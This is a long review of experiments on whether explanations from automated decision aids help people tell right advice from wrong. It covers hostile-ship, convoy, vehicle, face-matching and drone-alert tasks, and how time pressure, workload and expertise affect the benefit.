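Van de Merwe and colleagues counted the participants as experts in only four of the experiments they reviewed: one with licensed nuclear operators, one with airline pilots and two with drivers. Counting drivers as experts is generous, since most have little experience of supervising a self-driving car. In both driving studies, participants only had to watch, not intervene.

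Expertise could make an explanation more or less useful. A nuclear operator who reads "The pump tripped on low suction pressure" knows where to look next, while a student would learn almost nothing from it. But the operator may already have suspected low pressure, in which case the explanation would add little.

Licensed crews benefited in only two of the three nuclear experiments, so expertise does not guarantee a benefit. The studies of unmanned aircraft suggest that expertise is not necessary either, since the reviewers did not classify the participants as experts. What the information adds to the rest of the display seems to matter at least as much as the operator's expertise.

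Comparing the professionals in these studies with the students in the vehicle or ship-collision tasks cannot settle the question, because the tasks differ as much as the people. A proper test would give experts and novices the same task, with and without explanations, and compare how much each group benefited. If explanations helped only the experts, by 0.43 standard deviations, the test would need as many people as the comparison of static and dynamic tasks, including about 340 experts. Designs in which each person uses both displays would need fewer, but studies of this kind have typically included only a few dozen professionals.

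The small number of professionals studied also makes it hard to tell whether training keeps people from relying too much on a display, though the signs so far are not encouraging. Licensed nuclear operators made fewer checks when a display showed the start-up system's progress, and the group of students and navigators in Madsen and colleagues' study tended towards passive decisions.

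## Do people ignore the explanation, or read it and gain nothing?

An explanation can fail to improve decisions in four ways. Users may not look at it. They may read it without understanding it. It may repeat what they can already see. Or they may understand it and still be unable to tell right advice from wrong.

Suppose a navigation app recommends a detour because of an accident ahead. A driver who is watching the road may never read the message. Another may read it and wrongly conclude that the road is closed. A driver who can already see flashing lights learns nothing from it. A driver who does learn of the accident from the message may still not know how long it will take to clear, which determines whether the detour is worth taking. Larger text would help only the driver who never read the message.

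### Evidence that would identify each failure

| Failure | What would show it | What the hostile-ship experiment recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Users do not look | Eye tracking, or no extra time when the text appears or changes | A pause 0.6 seconds longer when the text first appeared |
| Users misunderstand | Wrong answers to questions about what the message means | Nothing |
| The text repeats what users can see | People without the text already know what it says | When people without the text chose the right ship, they also named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time |
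| The text does not separate right advice from wrong | People follow more of both kinds, or do not change what they follow | People with the text followed slightly more of both kinds |

Studies often omit the measures in the first two rows. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) acknowledges that its designers assumed participants would look at all explanations equally carefully. They now ask whether people look more closely when the advice contradicts their first instinct.

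Eye tracking can show whether people looked at an explanation, but not whether they understood it. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers usually treat frequent looks at an automated system as a sign of distrust, because people check what they do not trust. A long look at an explanation could therefore mean interest, confusion or suspicion. Measuring whether people follow the aid's advice when it is wrong shows whether the explanation worked, but not why it failed if it didn't.

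### Where people look

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment with 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. They made a prescribing decision, saw an AI system's recommendation with explanations, and then decided again. Some recommendations were unsafe. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they paid no more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. How useful they said the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

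The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanation to find out what. They may have relied on their own knowledge of the patient's condition. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also reports that doctors paid equal attention to explanations for safe and unsafe advice, and that they stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though they did not stop every unsafe one. The two papers describe such similar simulations that it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence. A sample of 19 could also be too small to detect a moderate difference in attention.

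People who do look at an explanation have less attention for other things. In a static task in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people checked a hospital's shift plan with help from an AI system. The plan received a median of 71.2% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) without explanations and 63.5% with them. The paper suggests the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. Checking less saves effort if the AI's advice is right, but is risky if the AI has missed a problem in the plan. In a dynamic task, the evidence may also have changed by the time the person looks back.

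Studies of moving vehicles also suggest that people look at the extra information. In the study that Seeing Machines summarised, drivers looked at the uncertainty bar but did not then check the road. Vogl and colleagues report that the extra panel changed how Army pilots scanned the screen, so the pilots probably did not ignore it. Unlike the hostile-ship text, however, neither display gave reasons for a particular recommendation, and no eye-tracking study covered here has tested that kind of message in a fully dynamic task.

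### Did the players keep reading?

In their discussion, Patton and colleagues conclude from the longer pause that ignoring the text was not the reason it failed to help. In their limitations section, they speculate that people "largely ignored" it after its first appearance. Both could be true of someone who read the text once and then stopped. But in that case, ignoring the later messages could be part of the reason for the null result, and the longer pause does not rule that out.

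The timing analysis used more observations than there were people in the group, so the pause was probably not limited to each person's first trial. People may have read the text once per trial, when it first appeared. If so, they read it when it was least useful, because it appeared at the sixth move, when the aid had little evidence. People with explanations went on to make 16.5 moves on average, so the count they saw at the start would have been a poor guide to how strong the evidence was when they answered.

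The recorded times between moves might show whether people kept reading the explanations. The aid sometimes switched which ship it marked as hostile, and the text then named a different ship. If people with the text slowed down more at those moments than people who saw only the highlight move, the people with the text were probably still reading it.

Even if people had stopped reading the explanations, they might have had good reason to, because they found them useless. Making the explanations more prominent would then only distract them.

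### Was the text redundant?

The text added only the ship's behaviour and a count of matching moves to what the highlight showed. Once people were watching the right ship, they could nearly always work out its behaviour, with or without the text. Patton and colleagues therefore suggest the text may have added little to what people could see for themselves.

This explains why the text did not help people name the behaviour, but not why it did not help them choose a ship. They chose the wrong ship in about 19% of trials. The count was also new information for anyone who had not kept track, and a low count should have been a warning.

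The warning was weak, however. A hostile ship follows its plan on about 75% of moves. If moves are independent, it will match the plan on 10 or fewer of 15 moves about 31% of the time, so a player who saw "10 out of the last 15" could not conclude that the aid had picked the wrong ship. Knowing whether another ship had matched nearly as often would have helped more, but the text gave no count for the runner-up. Even a player who read and understood every message would therefore have had trouble spotting the aid's mistakes.

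### A convoy experiment that varied what people could see

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory study, varied both the explanation and the other information on the screen. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering their commander's questions. A software agent recommended 18 route changes over three missions, and 6 of them were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason, and a third saw both, plus the age of the report behind the reason. Bhaskara used the agent's messages about fog and other hazards to illustrate levels of transparency.

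In one experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the other, it also showed hazards on the proposed route, and the reasons were longer, listing each hazard and the weight the agent gave it. Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. The last column of the table is estimated from the groups' overall scores.

| Message | One route on map: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | One route: right advice rejected (of 12) | Both routes on map: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Both routes: right advice rejected (of 12) |
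|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | about 3.8 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | about 3.8 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | about 3.1 |

When the map showed one route, giving the reason cut the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 54% to 19%, and barely increased the share of right advice they rejected. This is a much better result than in the vehicle experiments, where explanations rarely helped people reject wrong advice. The task also involved a changing situation and several competing duties, although the simulation paused while people decided.

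The reason probably helped because people could check it. The commander had told them by message whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. If the agent gave fog as its reason, people knew which of those messages to recall. The fog symbol was already on the map, so an explanation can be useful even when it names something visible, as long as it shows how that thing bears on the recommendation. The hostile-ship players had no independent report to check the aid's count against.

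When the map showed both routes, the reasons made no clear difference. They may have been redundant, because people could compare the routes themselves. For wrong advice alone, the fuller map seems to have worked as well as the reasons did with the simpler map (1.00 accepted compared with 1.14). But people with the fuller map also rejected nearly a third of the right advice. They had become more likely to refuse recommendations in general, and their overall accuracy without reasons was about 73%, compared with 78% for the same group with the simpler map.

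A good explanation could therefore still have helped people using the fuller map. The longer messages may have failed because they listed hazards already on the map, because people did not read them fully, or because the weights did not show which recommendations were wrong. The two maps were also tested in separate experiments, so differences between the participants could have contributed to the results.

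Adding the report's age to the simpler map removed most of the benefit. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), an analysis of eye movements, Wright and colleagues think that people who were shown no reasons accepted wrong advice out of complacency, whereas those who saw both the reasons and the report's age made the same mistake probably because they were overwhelmed and could not make sense of the information.

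The ratings in the longer report do not support the second explanation very well. People who saw how old the report was did not report more overall workload than those who saw only the reason, and they felt less rushed and less frustrated. Their scores on questions about comprehension were not significantly lower either. They may simply have been unsure whether an old report was a reason to reject the advice. The eye-tracking data cannot settle this, because the study used measures such as pupil size and total fixations to estimate workload, not to check whether people looked at the message.

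### What the hostile-ship players lost by choosing

With six ships to choose from, the formula for team accuracy needs one more term, because a player who rejects wrong advice may still pick another harmless ship. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *a* the share of right advice that people follow, *b* the share of wrong advice that they follow, and *m* their accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. Then

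team accuracy = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*m*.

The figures below are approximate reconstructions from published averages. They cover only the choice of ship and ignore errors in naming its behaviour.

The aid was right 87% of the time, and people followed 87% of all its recommendations and 71% of the wrong ones. Overall compliance is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so

*a* = (0.87 − 0.13 × 0.71) / 0.87 ≈ 0.89.

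People therefore rejected right advice in about 9% of trials (0.87 × 0.11) and accepted wrong advice in another 9% (0.13 × 0.71). The two errors were equally common because compliance happened to equal reliability. People rejected wrong advice in only about 4% of trials. Since they found the right ship in about 81% of trials overall, *m* must be about 0.75, although rounding in the published figures allows any value from about 0.5 to 1.

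The next table uses 0.75 to show what different changes in behaviour would have achieved.

| Behaviour | Right ship chosen |
|---|---|
| As measured | 81% |
| Following half as much wrong advice | 84% |
| Rejecting half as much right advice | 85% |
| Following every recommendation | 87% |
| Following all right advice and no wrong advice | 97% |

An explanation that helped people recognise every mistake would have been worth 16 points, and one that persuaded them to always follow the aid would have been worth 6. The actual explanation was worth much less than 6 points.

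| | Highlight only | Highlight and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| Wrong advice followed | 68% | 74% |
| Right ship found by following advice | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| Right ship found after rejecting wrong advice | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Right ship found in total | 80.3% | 80.9% |

The explanation group gained about 1.2 points by following correct advice more often and lost about 0.6 by following wrong advice more often, for a net gain of about 0.6 points. This calculation assumes that the aid was equally reliable for both groups, and rounding could change the result by about a point either way, so it does not show that the explanation helped. If the small differences are real, they suggest that people agreed with the aid more often, not that they became better at judging its advice.

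*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern for advice from an AI system that combined several types of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

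### When it is better to follow everything

Hostile-ship players would have found the right ship more often if they had followed every recommendation. Selective use does better than that only if

(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*m* > *r*(1 − *a*).

The players gained about 3 points by correcting the aid and lost about 9 by rejecting good advice. They rejected more than two correct recommendations for every incorrect one.

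Rejecting 13% of the aid's recommendations is useful only if most of the rejected ones are wrong. Patton and colleagues describe 87% compliance, which equals the aid's reliability, as the more calibrated level. But people who followed 87% of recommendations at random would find the right ship in only about 77% of trials, compared with 87% if they followed them all.

If players kept choosing in the same way, following the aid selectively would beat always following it only if its reliability were below about 67%. In the convoy experiment with the simpler map, the agent was right two thirds of the time, so always following it would have scored 67%. People got 78% right when the agent gave no reasons and 87% when it did. They had independent information about the hazards, and the agent made more mistakes for them to catch.

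Always following the aid also has drawbacks that the formula does not include. A person who never checks the aid may not notice when it becomes less reliable. The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, but in a real navy some mistakes would be worse than others.

### Why trust can rise without changing behaviour

The one clear effect of the hostile-ship explanation was higher trust. Higher trust changes a decision only if it changes which option the person prefers. Suppose a driver thinks a navigation app is right 70% of the time and their own judgement is right 60% of the time. If an explanation raises the app's figure to 80%, the driver trusts the app more but takes the same exit. A driver who can see that the exit is blocked won't take it at either level of trust.

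The ship players also had little room to increase their compliance, since those without the explanation already followed 86% of recommendations. Players may have refused some of the others because the ships' movements gave strong evidence against the recommendation, which a slightly higher opinion of the aid would not outweigh.

Ratings and behaviour are only moderately related in other research too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often (*r* = 0.43, where *r* is now a correlation). But these ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in following advice and 7% of the variation in how often people used the explanations to decide. Reported reliance tended to be higher among people who used the explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence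 more. These correlations do not show whether explanations increased reliance or people who already relied on the system paid more attention to its explanations.

Higher trust can accompany worse decisions. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment with the simpler map, the group that saw the reason but not the report's age accepted wrong advice least often and also had the lowest average trust in the agent. Its average was 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 in the group without reasons and 61.6 in the group that also saw the report's age. Only the difference between the lowest and highest averages was statistically significant. The people who judged the agent most accurately may have trusted it less because they noticed more of its mistakes.

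An explanation can change behaviour more when people distrust a good aid enough to ignore it. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes experiments with a simulated aid that sometimes raised false alarms. After seeing its errors, people distrusted even reliable versions and relied more on themselves. They relied on the aid more when they learned why it might err, for example because a tree's shading can look like a person.

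## Do time pressure and competing tasks cancel the benefit?

People may also gain nothing from an explanation because they are too busy to use it. Patton and colleagues suspect this happened to the hostile-ship players, who had to keep track of how six ships had moved. In the vehicle task, a shorter deadline made people less accurate, but it does not seem to have cancelled the benefit of a more detailed display. Doing other tasks at the same time may cancel it, though the evidence is less clear. Neither experiment varied the effort of remembering evidence as it builds up, which is the load Patton and colleagues suspect.

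### How remembering could compete with reading

To spot a ship that is shadowing them, players have to remember which ships copied each of their last few moves. Using the explanation also takes up working memory, because players must read it, find the ship it names, and compare the stated count with what they remember. They may forget some of the moves while doing this, or skim the explanation and take in little of it. The explanation improves the decision only if it helps more than what players would otherwise have done or remembered in that time.

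Patton and colleagues argue that the ship task demanded so much mental effort that people had no capacity left to learn it while they had the aid, which would explain why they did badly after losing it. In the terms of psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory, the task's intrinsic load (the effort it demands) left no room for germane load (the effort that goes into learning). Patton and colleagues think the same lack of capacity may have kept people from using the explanation. They add that Zhang and colleagues offered a similar reason for a null result in a study that gave drivers explanations of a self-driving car's lane changes.

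Players' working memory may not have been so full. Once the aid had highlighted a ship, they could watch that ship and largely ignore the other five, and Patton and colleagues had predicted that the aid would free up working memory. Many psychologists also think that people remember words and locations in partly separate stores, in which case reading a sentence would interfere less with remembering the ships' movements than looking at a second map would. If the players who had seen explanations really did do better after losing the aid, they must have had enough capacity to learn something from the text.

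Players with capacity to spare might still reasonably skip the text. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model the choice between accepting an AI system's advice and working out the answer alone. Let *A* be the chance that the advice is right, *H* the chance that the person would be right alone, *e* the cost of the effort, and *s* the stakes, meaning the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. The person does best to accept the advice if

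*A* ≥ *H* − *e*/*s*.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and the effort is equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Then *e*/*s* is 0.1, and a person who would be right 85% of the time should still follow an aid that is right 80% of the time. Likewise, reading an explanation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than *e*/*s*, which is 10 percentage points in this example. A second task makes *e* larger, because reading takes attention away from that task.

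If people reasoned this way, they would want more information when more was at stake. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in an experiment where people could choose a more detailed display for each mission. They chose it for 40% of missions when a mistake would cost them more money and for 37% when it would cost less, which is not a significant difference. Difficulty mattered more, as the missions for which people chose the detailed display were rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. So people do seek extra information when a decision gets harder, at least when nothing else needs their attention.

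### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission in the vehicle task. With 12 seconds, people used the aid's advice less accurately and reported more workload. The people given 12 seconds also caught fewer of the aid's errors, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Higher transparency improved accuracy and trust but did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

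Twelve seconds is tight for this task but not extreme. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues and Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took 11 to 18 seconds on average, and people made them faster with the detailed display. If a detailed display saves time, people who have it should suffer less from a short deadline, so its benefit should grow. Under the workload account, the benefit should shrink, because people in a hurry cannot take in the extra detail.

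The table uses invented accuracy figures to show the possibilities.

| Display | 25 seconds | 12 seconds, if the benefit grows | 12 seconds, if it stays the same | 12 seconds, if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed | 82% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| More detailed | 86% | 84% | 80% | 76% |

Tatasciore and Loft found no sign that the benefit grew. That alone does not show whether the benefit survived, because in the last two columns, too, the detailed display does not reduce the harm from the deadline. But they say that higher transparency improved accuracy and do not limit this to the longer deadline, which fits a benefit that stayed about the same better than one that disappeared.

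A study could easily miss a partial loss of the benefit under a short deadline. Suppose the benefit is 0.43 standard deviations with the long deadline, each person works under all four combinations of display and deadline, and the chance errors in the benefits measured at the two deadlines are independent. It would then take about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a complete loss of the benefit, and about 340 to have the same chance of detecting a loss of half. Four of the same group's other vehicle experiments had 73, 88, 131 and 193 participants.

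Under time pressure, people became less accurate with both the detailed display and the simpler one. Tatasciore and Loft take their result to mean that time pressure can affect how people process the detailed information. That may be so, but the deadline could have made the basic task of comparing two vehicles harder, and that task is the same with either display.

The workload ratings also provide little evidence that the detailed display was a burden to read. Tatasciore and Loft found no difference in workload between the displays, and when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's vehicle experiments, people reported slightly less workload with more detail. Gegoff and colleagues credit the icons and graphs for this, and suggest that text may add to workload. The hostile-ship explanation was a sentence, so it may have taken more effort to read.

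### Adding other tasks

Under a deadline, people have less time to make a decision, but they can still spend all of it on that decision. With competing tasks, they also have to switch back and forth and remember where they left off. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) studied competing tasks by having people do other work, without automated help, alongside the vehicle task.

Overall, according to later papers from the same group, people with more transparency were better at telling good advice from bad, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. They were also more inclined to agree in general. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency made no overall difference to decision time, workload or trust. In their paper on adjustable displays, they add that transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy caused by the extra tasks.

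The detailed display could have improved accuracy overall without helping people while they were busy. For example, if it raised accuracy by six points without the extra tasks and by nothing with them, the average gain would be three points. Similarly, people could have decided faster with the extra tasks and slower without them, leaving the average time unchanged. Patton and colleagues cite the experiment when they suggest that, as tasks get harder, the effects of dividing attention may offset the benefit of transparency. The overall results are consistent with this but do not demonstrate it.

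The greater tendency to agree is worrying when people have several things to do. Someone with only a moment for each recommendation may see that the aid has given reasons, assume the recommendation is sound, and move on. With a reliable aid, accepting the recommendation would usually be right, but the explanation would not have helped the person notice the aid's mistakes.

Some transparency may become more useful under load. Tatasciore and colleagues point to experiments by Wiczorek and others, in which participants also had a second task without automation and graded alarms ("OK", "potentially too high", "too high") gave better results than two-state alarms. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check advice may depend more on an indication of how likely it is to be right, and that a detailed display could help in a similar way if it made checking quicker. However,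 a graded alarm can be read at a glance, so these results do not show that a busy person would benefit from a sentence of explanation.

Other experiments with several tasks do not show a general loss of benefit. In Wright and colleagues' convoy study, participants had other duties but still benefited from being given the reason behind each route change, although the simulation paused while they decided. Army pilots with four tasks multitasked better with an extra panel, judging by the averages Vogl and colleagues report. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators still understood a steering system's reasoning better with a more transparent display when traffic was complex. Of these three studies, only the one with navigators varied how demanding the situation was, and it measured understanding, not whether people followed the right advice.

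### Advice without reasons

Recent studies of AI advice under time pressure have mostly tested recommendations without explanations. They are still relevant because time pressure may change how readily people follow an aid, and therefore how much an explanation can help.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The first column of results below was calculated backwards from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

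| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The advice helped most when people had the least time to look. It cut the accuracy gap between the shortest and longest viewing times from 4.8 percentage points to 2.2, though people remained much less accurate than the system. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance under time pressure, but they also note that people who make more errors have more occasions to switch. Dividing the changed answers by the initial errors gives about 48%, 49% and 46% across the viewing times, so people under time pressure switched more mostly because they disagreed with the system more often, and were hardly more willing to adopt its answer when they disagreed.

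When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate. The relative drop was 44% after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. The differences between viewing times were not significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of time pressure on misuse. An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues with an easier set of faces showed the same general pattern, but without significant effects.

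The type of time pressure matters for explanations. Participants had unlimited time to answer, so they would have had time to read an explanation. But if the system had said that the two noses differed, they could not have checked, because the faces were no longer on the screen. Explanations in a dynamic task may likewise refer to evidence that has disappeared.

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision and with or without AI recommendations. They expected people to rely more on the AI under time pressure. People felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice (69 compared with 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only 4 seconds (71 compared with 73). But the only factor they report as affecting the decisions themselves is the type of scenario. They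 give no figure for how often people followed the advice, and lower feelings of responsibility do not establish that people relied on the AI too much.

In Baker, Hinton and colleagues' *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), 17 people searched for targets in a virtual-reality drone task while coloured markers showed an AI system's judgment. One version of the system was faster but less accurate than the other. When the marker was wrong, people were right 50% of the time with the faster version and 61% with the slower one. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view first. That is plausible, but the versions also differed in accuracy, so the delay alone may not explain the result. Workload was high throughout, so the experiment cannot show its effect.

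*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. On average, they did slightly worse with a decision aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Advice therefore does not always help busy people, and when the advice is of little use, explaining it can add little.

### Practice and attention

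If people fail to use explanations because they lack mental capacity, those with more capacity should benefit more. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only for people with better attention control. This supports the general version of the workload account more than the version about memory, because the vehicle task keeps all the evidence on the screen. People with better attention control may also differ in other ways, such as how well they understood the training.

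Practice should have a similar effect, since a familiar task takes less effort. In the second experiment of their paper on adjustable displays, Tatasciore and colleagues had 88 people complete three blocks of 50 missions, one with the simpler display, one with the detailed display and one with a choice between them. The order varied, so the researchers could compare the displays among people at the same stage of practice. The displays made no clear difference in the first block, but in the third, people with the detailed display were better at telling good advice from bad (by 0.60 standard deviations) and decided faster (by 0.66).

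Each of these comparisons had only about 30 people per display, so the lack of a difference in the first block could be chance. But if practice does matter, it offers another explanation of the hostile-ship result. Those players had only 16 trials with the aid, and Patton and colleagues suggest that people may need more exposure before they can fit an aid into a demanding decision. After 100 trials, a player might find the sentence easy to use, even though the ships moved in the same way and there was just as much to remember.

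### The experiment that is missing

To test the workload account, researchers would need to keep the aid and its explanation the same while varying how the evidence arrives and how busy people are. They could adapt the hostile-ship task by showing everyone recordings of the same games, so that the evidence and the aid's reliability would not depend on how each person moved.

In the accumulating version, people would watch 15 moves one at a time, with no record of earlier ones. In the static version, they would see all 15 moves as numbered paths on one screen, for the same total time. Half of each group would also listen for a callsign and respond to it, as the Army pilots did. In each of these four conditions, half the people would see the explanation and half would see only the highlighted ship. The competing accounts predict different benefits from the explanation.

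| If this is true | Static, one task | Static, two tasks | Accumulating, one task | Accumulating, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading competes with remembering and with other work | Clear benefit | Smaller | Smaller | Smallest |
| Only other tasks get in the way | Clear benefit | Smaller | Clear benefit | Smaller |
| The explanation replaces memory | Small benefit | Small | Larger | Larger |
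| The explanation cannot expose the aid's mistakes | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

The researchers should first make sure that the explanation helps in the static, single-task version. The original explanatory sentence might not help, so they could add the count for the second most suspicious ship. The aid should also be wrong often enough for them to measure misuse, and people should practise until their accuracy levels off, so that unfamiliarity is not mistaken for overload.

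The experiment would need about 680 people in total if each of the eight combinations had a separate group, no more than the simpler comparison of static and accumulating evidence. With 680 people, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that the second task reduces a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations to zero. Testing whether the benefit disappears only when time pressure and the second task are both present would take about 2,700. Fewer people would be enough if each person did several of the conditions, but what they learned from the explanation in one condition might help them in a later condition without it.

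Accuracy alone would not show whether reading the explanation had made people forget earlier moves. The researchers could occasionally stop a recording just after the text appeared and ask which way a particular ship had moved two turns earlier. If reading interferes with memory, people who had just seen the explanation should answer less accurately than those who had seen only the highlight.

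## Which forms of explanation suit a changing task?

A sentence giving the aid's reasons takes time to read, and it may still not show the user when the aid is wrong. In one experiment on a changing task, people did better with alerts that left out what they already knew. In another, they did better with displays that showed the recent past. Neither experiment included a conventional explanation for comparison. In a static task, researchers did compare a conventional explanation with one that let people ask for more detail, and the option to ask did not make decisions more accurate.

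| Alternative | Problem it addresses | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that leave out what the user knows | Messages that repeat known facts and use up time | Full alerts, without reasons in either case |
| Detail on request | Detail that people do not look at | A display that was always detailed, and one that was always simple |
| Facts about the situation | Advice that people cannot judge | No such facts |
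| Trails of past movement | Evidence that people forget and so cannot use to judge | No trails |
| Practice in gathering evidence and using the aid | Too little evidence, and good advice that goes unused | Trials without the aid |
| Explanations matched to the division of work | Information that the partner does not need | Teams that depended on each other to different degrees |

### Leaving out what the user already knows

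Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether a voice assistant could save time by leaving out what the listener already knew. For example, a navigation app could tell a commuter that "the bridge" is closed, but would need to tell a visitor which bridge. People in the study supervised four delivery drones on a screen of 24 numbers, such as battery levels and altitudes, and clicked on any number that crossed a danger threshold. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and nothing flashed or changed colour. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems, too many for the assistant to describe in full. A briefing before each scene covered either most of the coming problems (75%) or a few (30%).

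For 56 people, the assistant described each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order in which the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, a planning program decided which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. The program keeps an estimate of what the listener believes about each number. For every possible message *u*, it works out how likely the listener is to think that the message refers to problem *p*:

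*L*(*p* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *p*) × *P*(*p*).

*P*(*p*) is how likely the listener already thought that problem was, *S*(*u* | *p*) is how likely a speaker would be to use that message for it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A message then gets a higher score if the listener is likely to understand it and a lower one if it is costly to say:

score = log *L*(*p* | *u*) − *C*(*u*).

Suppose drone 3's battery is failing. The short alert, "battery low", takes 1.7 seconds and the full alert takes 2.8, the average lengths in the experiment. The scores below assume that each second subtracts 0.2 from the score, an invented figure.

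| Listener | Chance of thinking of drone 3 after the short alert | Score of short alert | Score of full alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects drone 3's battery to fail | 90% | −0.45 | −0.56 |
| Has no idea which drone it is | 25% | −1.73 | −0.56 |

The short alert is better for the first listener, and the full alert is better for the second. The real program plans a whole sequence of alerts, because the main drawback of a long alert is that it delays the next one. It searches for the sequence that should give the listener the most accurate understanding of what is currently wrong.

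| Measure | Planned alerts | Full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected when the briefing covered most of them | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected when the briefing covered few | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that the assistant mentioned | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems that the assistant mentioned | 83.2% | 0% |
| Late problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, so the benefit was clear only when people knew little beforehand. They also got better at telling real problems from false ones, so the benefit did not come from clicking more freely. They found the task no more mentally demanding with the planned alerts.

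After a short alert, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, while someone relying on the words alone would have been right 29.0% of the time. Some of that difference probably came from the screen, since a person who heard "battery low" could check the four battery readings. But people were also more likely to click first on a reading they had expected to fail, even after Das and colleagues controlled for the displayed values. Measured from the start of the alert, people found the right number about half a second sooner with short alerts than with full ones, but they needed more time after the alert ended.

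Brevity may not have been the main reason for the benefit. The planner also chose different problems and saved time for late ones, and Das and colleagues note that their experiment cannot separate these changes. Over the 20 scenes, the planner produced 49 messages, only nine more than the 40 full alerts. By a rough count from the published figures, the briefings left out about 33 of the 70 problems, so 40 full alerts could have mentioned most of those. An assistant that gave full alerts but skipped whatever the briefing had covered might have done nearly as well, and a future experiment could test this with a third group.

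Two features of the experiment made the planner's job easier than it would be in practice. The planner had an exact record of what the briefing covered, whereas a real assistant would have to infer what its user had noticed and remembered. The alerts were also always true, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch a false one.

The planned alerts also did not clearly help people remember more afterwards. When Das and colleagues asked after each scene which numbers had become critical, the two groups' answers were about equally accurate overall. One participant who had the planned alerts wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues warn that good performance does not show lasting understanding, which matters if someone has to hand over to a colleague, learn the job or review a decision later. The researchers cannot tell whether participants forgot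 what they had understood or never formed a full picture of the scene.

The alerts stated facts without giving reasons, but a designer could apply the same principle to reasons. The hostile-ship aid, for example, could leave out the ship's behaviour, which players could usually see for themselves, and show a message only when there was reason to doubt the recommendation, such as a second ship with almost as many matching moves. Players would have less to read, and they would know from any new message that the recommendation needed checking.

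### Letting people ask for more

An aid can let users decide when they want more detail instead of estimating what they know. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. They tested this in two versions of the vehicle task, with an aid that was right 80% of the time. They compared letting people choose the display with giving them only the simpler one or only the detailed one.

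In the first experiment, 73 students saw the conditions of each mission for six seconds before choosing a display. They chose the detailed one on 39% of missions, mostly those that looked hard. In the second, 88 students started each mission with the simpler display and could add the detail with one click. They did so on 43% of missions. Students differed widely, however, and 21 of the 88 never added the detail while 12 always did.

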